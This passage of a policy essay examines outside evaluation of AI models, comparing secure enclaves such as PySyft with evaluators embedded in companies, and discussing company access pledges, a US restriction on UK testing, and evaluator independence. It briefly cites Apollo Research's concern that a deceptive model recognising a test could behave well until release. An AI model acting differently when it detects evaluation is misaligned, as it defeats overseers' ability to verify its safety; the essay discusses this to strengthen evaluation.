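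If Anthropic was worried about another incident, an enclave that blocked outgoing traffic could have kept an agent from reaching a stranger's software project. But the institute would have had to build a simulated network for the model to attack, and might have learned less about how the model behaves on the real internet. If the reason was the White House's wish to go first, better software would have made no difference. The US government would have wanted to control when another country learned what the model could do, rather than to protect the weights or the test questions, and an enclave that returned accurate results would have defeated that purpose.

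The restriction did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers are still not required to provide this access.

PySyft cannot change this, because the owner keeps a veto. The technology can make a refusal harder to justify in public, but only if the company has to give its reasons, and Anthropic gave very few.

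### Access and evidence

In September 2026 several AI companies promised outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responded by asking how to ensure that the evaluations' results would be useful.

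The objection in that title also applies to the PySyft trials. In trials ranging from LinkedIn's feed to Gemini, outsiders gained access but produced little public evidence about the systems' effects or safety. Besides access, such evidence requires a good question, a suitable comparison, a large enough sample and a published result.

Supporters of secure access can reply that none of this matters if the evaluator never gets access. Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2025 that protecting both sides' secrets is necessary for effective outside evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need to examine what happens inside a model, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Without that access, evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about a model's safety.

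Both arguments are sound, since access can be necessary without being enough. But Apollo's argument supports some kinds of secure access much more than others. Gemini still processes prompts that are hidden from Google, so it could detect that it was being tested. Pour Demain's design addresses this problem more directly, because an auditor could compare the model's activations with its answers.

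Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. To find those, evaluators would have to see unfinished versions of the model, its training data, and how staff responded to warning signs. An enclave could hold an unfinished model or a training dataset, but it would be of little use for finding out why a manager ignored a warning, which an evaluator working inside the company could ask about.

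The companies have so far put more effort into that approach. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had set out conditions for such work, under which evaluators should control what they publish, disclose their methods, findings and level of access, and refuse any payment that depends on the result. The Gemini trial would not meet the condition on disclosing findings, because its report to Google was confidential.

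Embedded evaluators and enclaves could work well together. An evaluator inside the company could learn which versions of a model deserve attention, then test them in an enclave with questions the company cannot see. But under both arrangements, the company decides who comes back. Bak-Coleman warns that the prospect of future access can influence an evaluator's findings, and imagines one who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing. An enclave doesn't remove that pressure, because the company still sees his conclusions. A legal right to return would protect him better. SB 315 may not provide one, because the developer commissions the audit and, if it can also choose the auditor, could hire someone else the following year.
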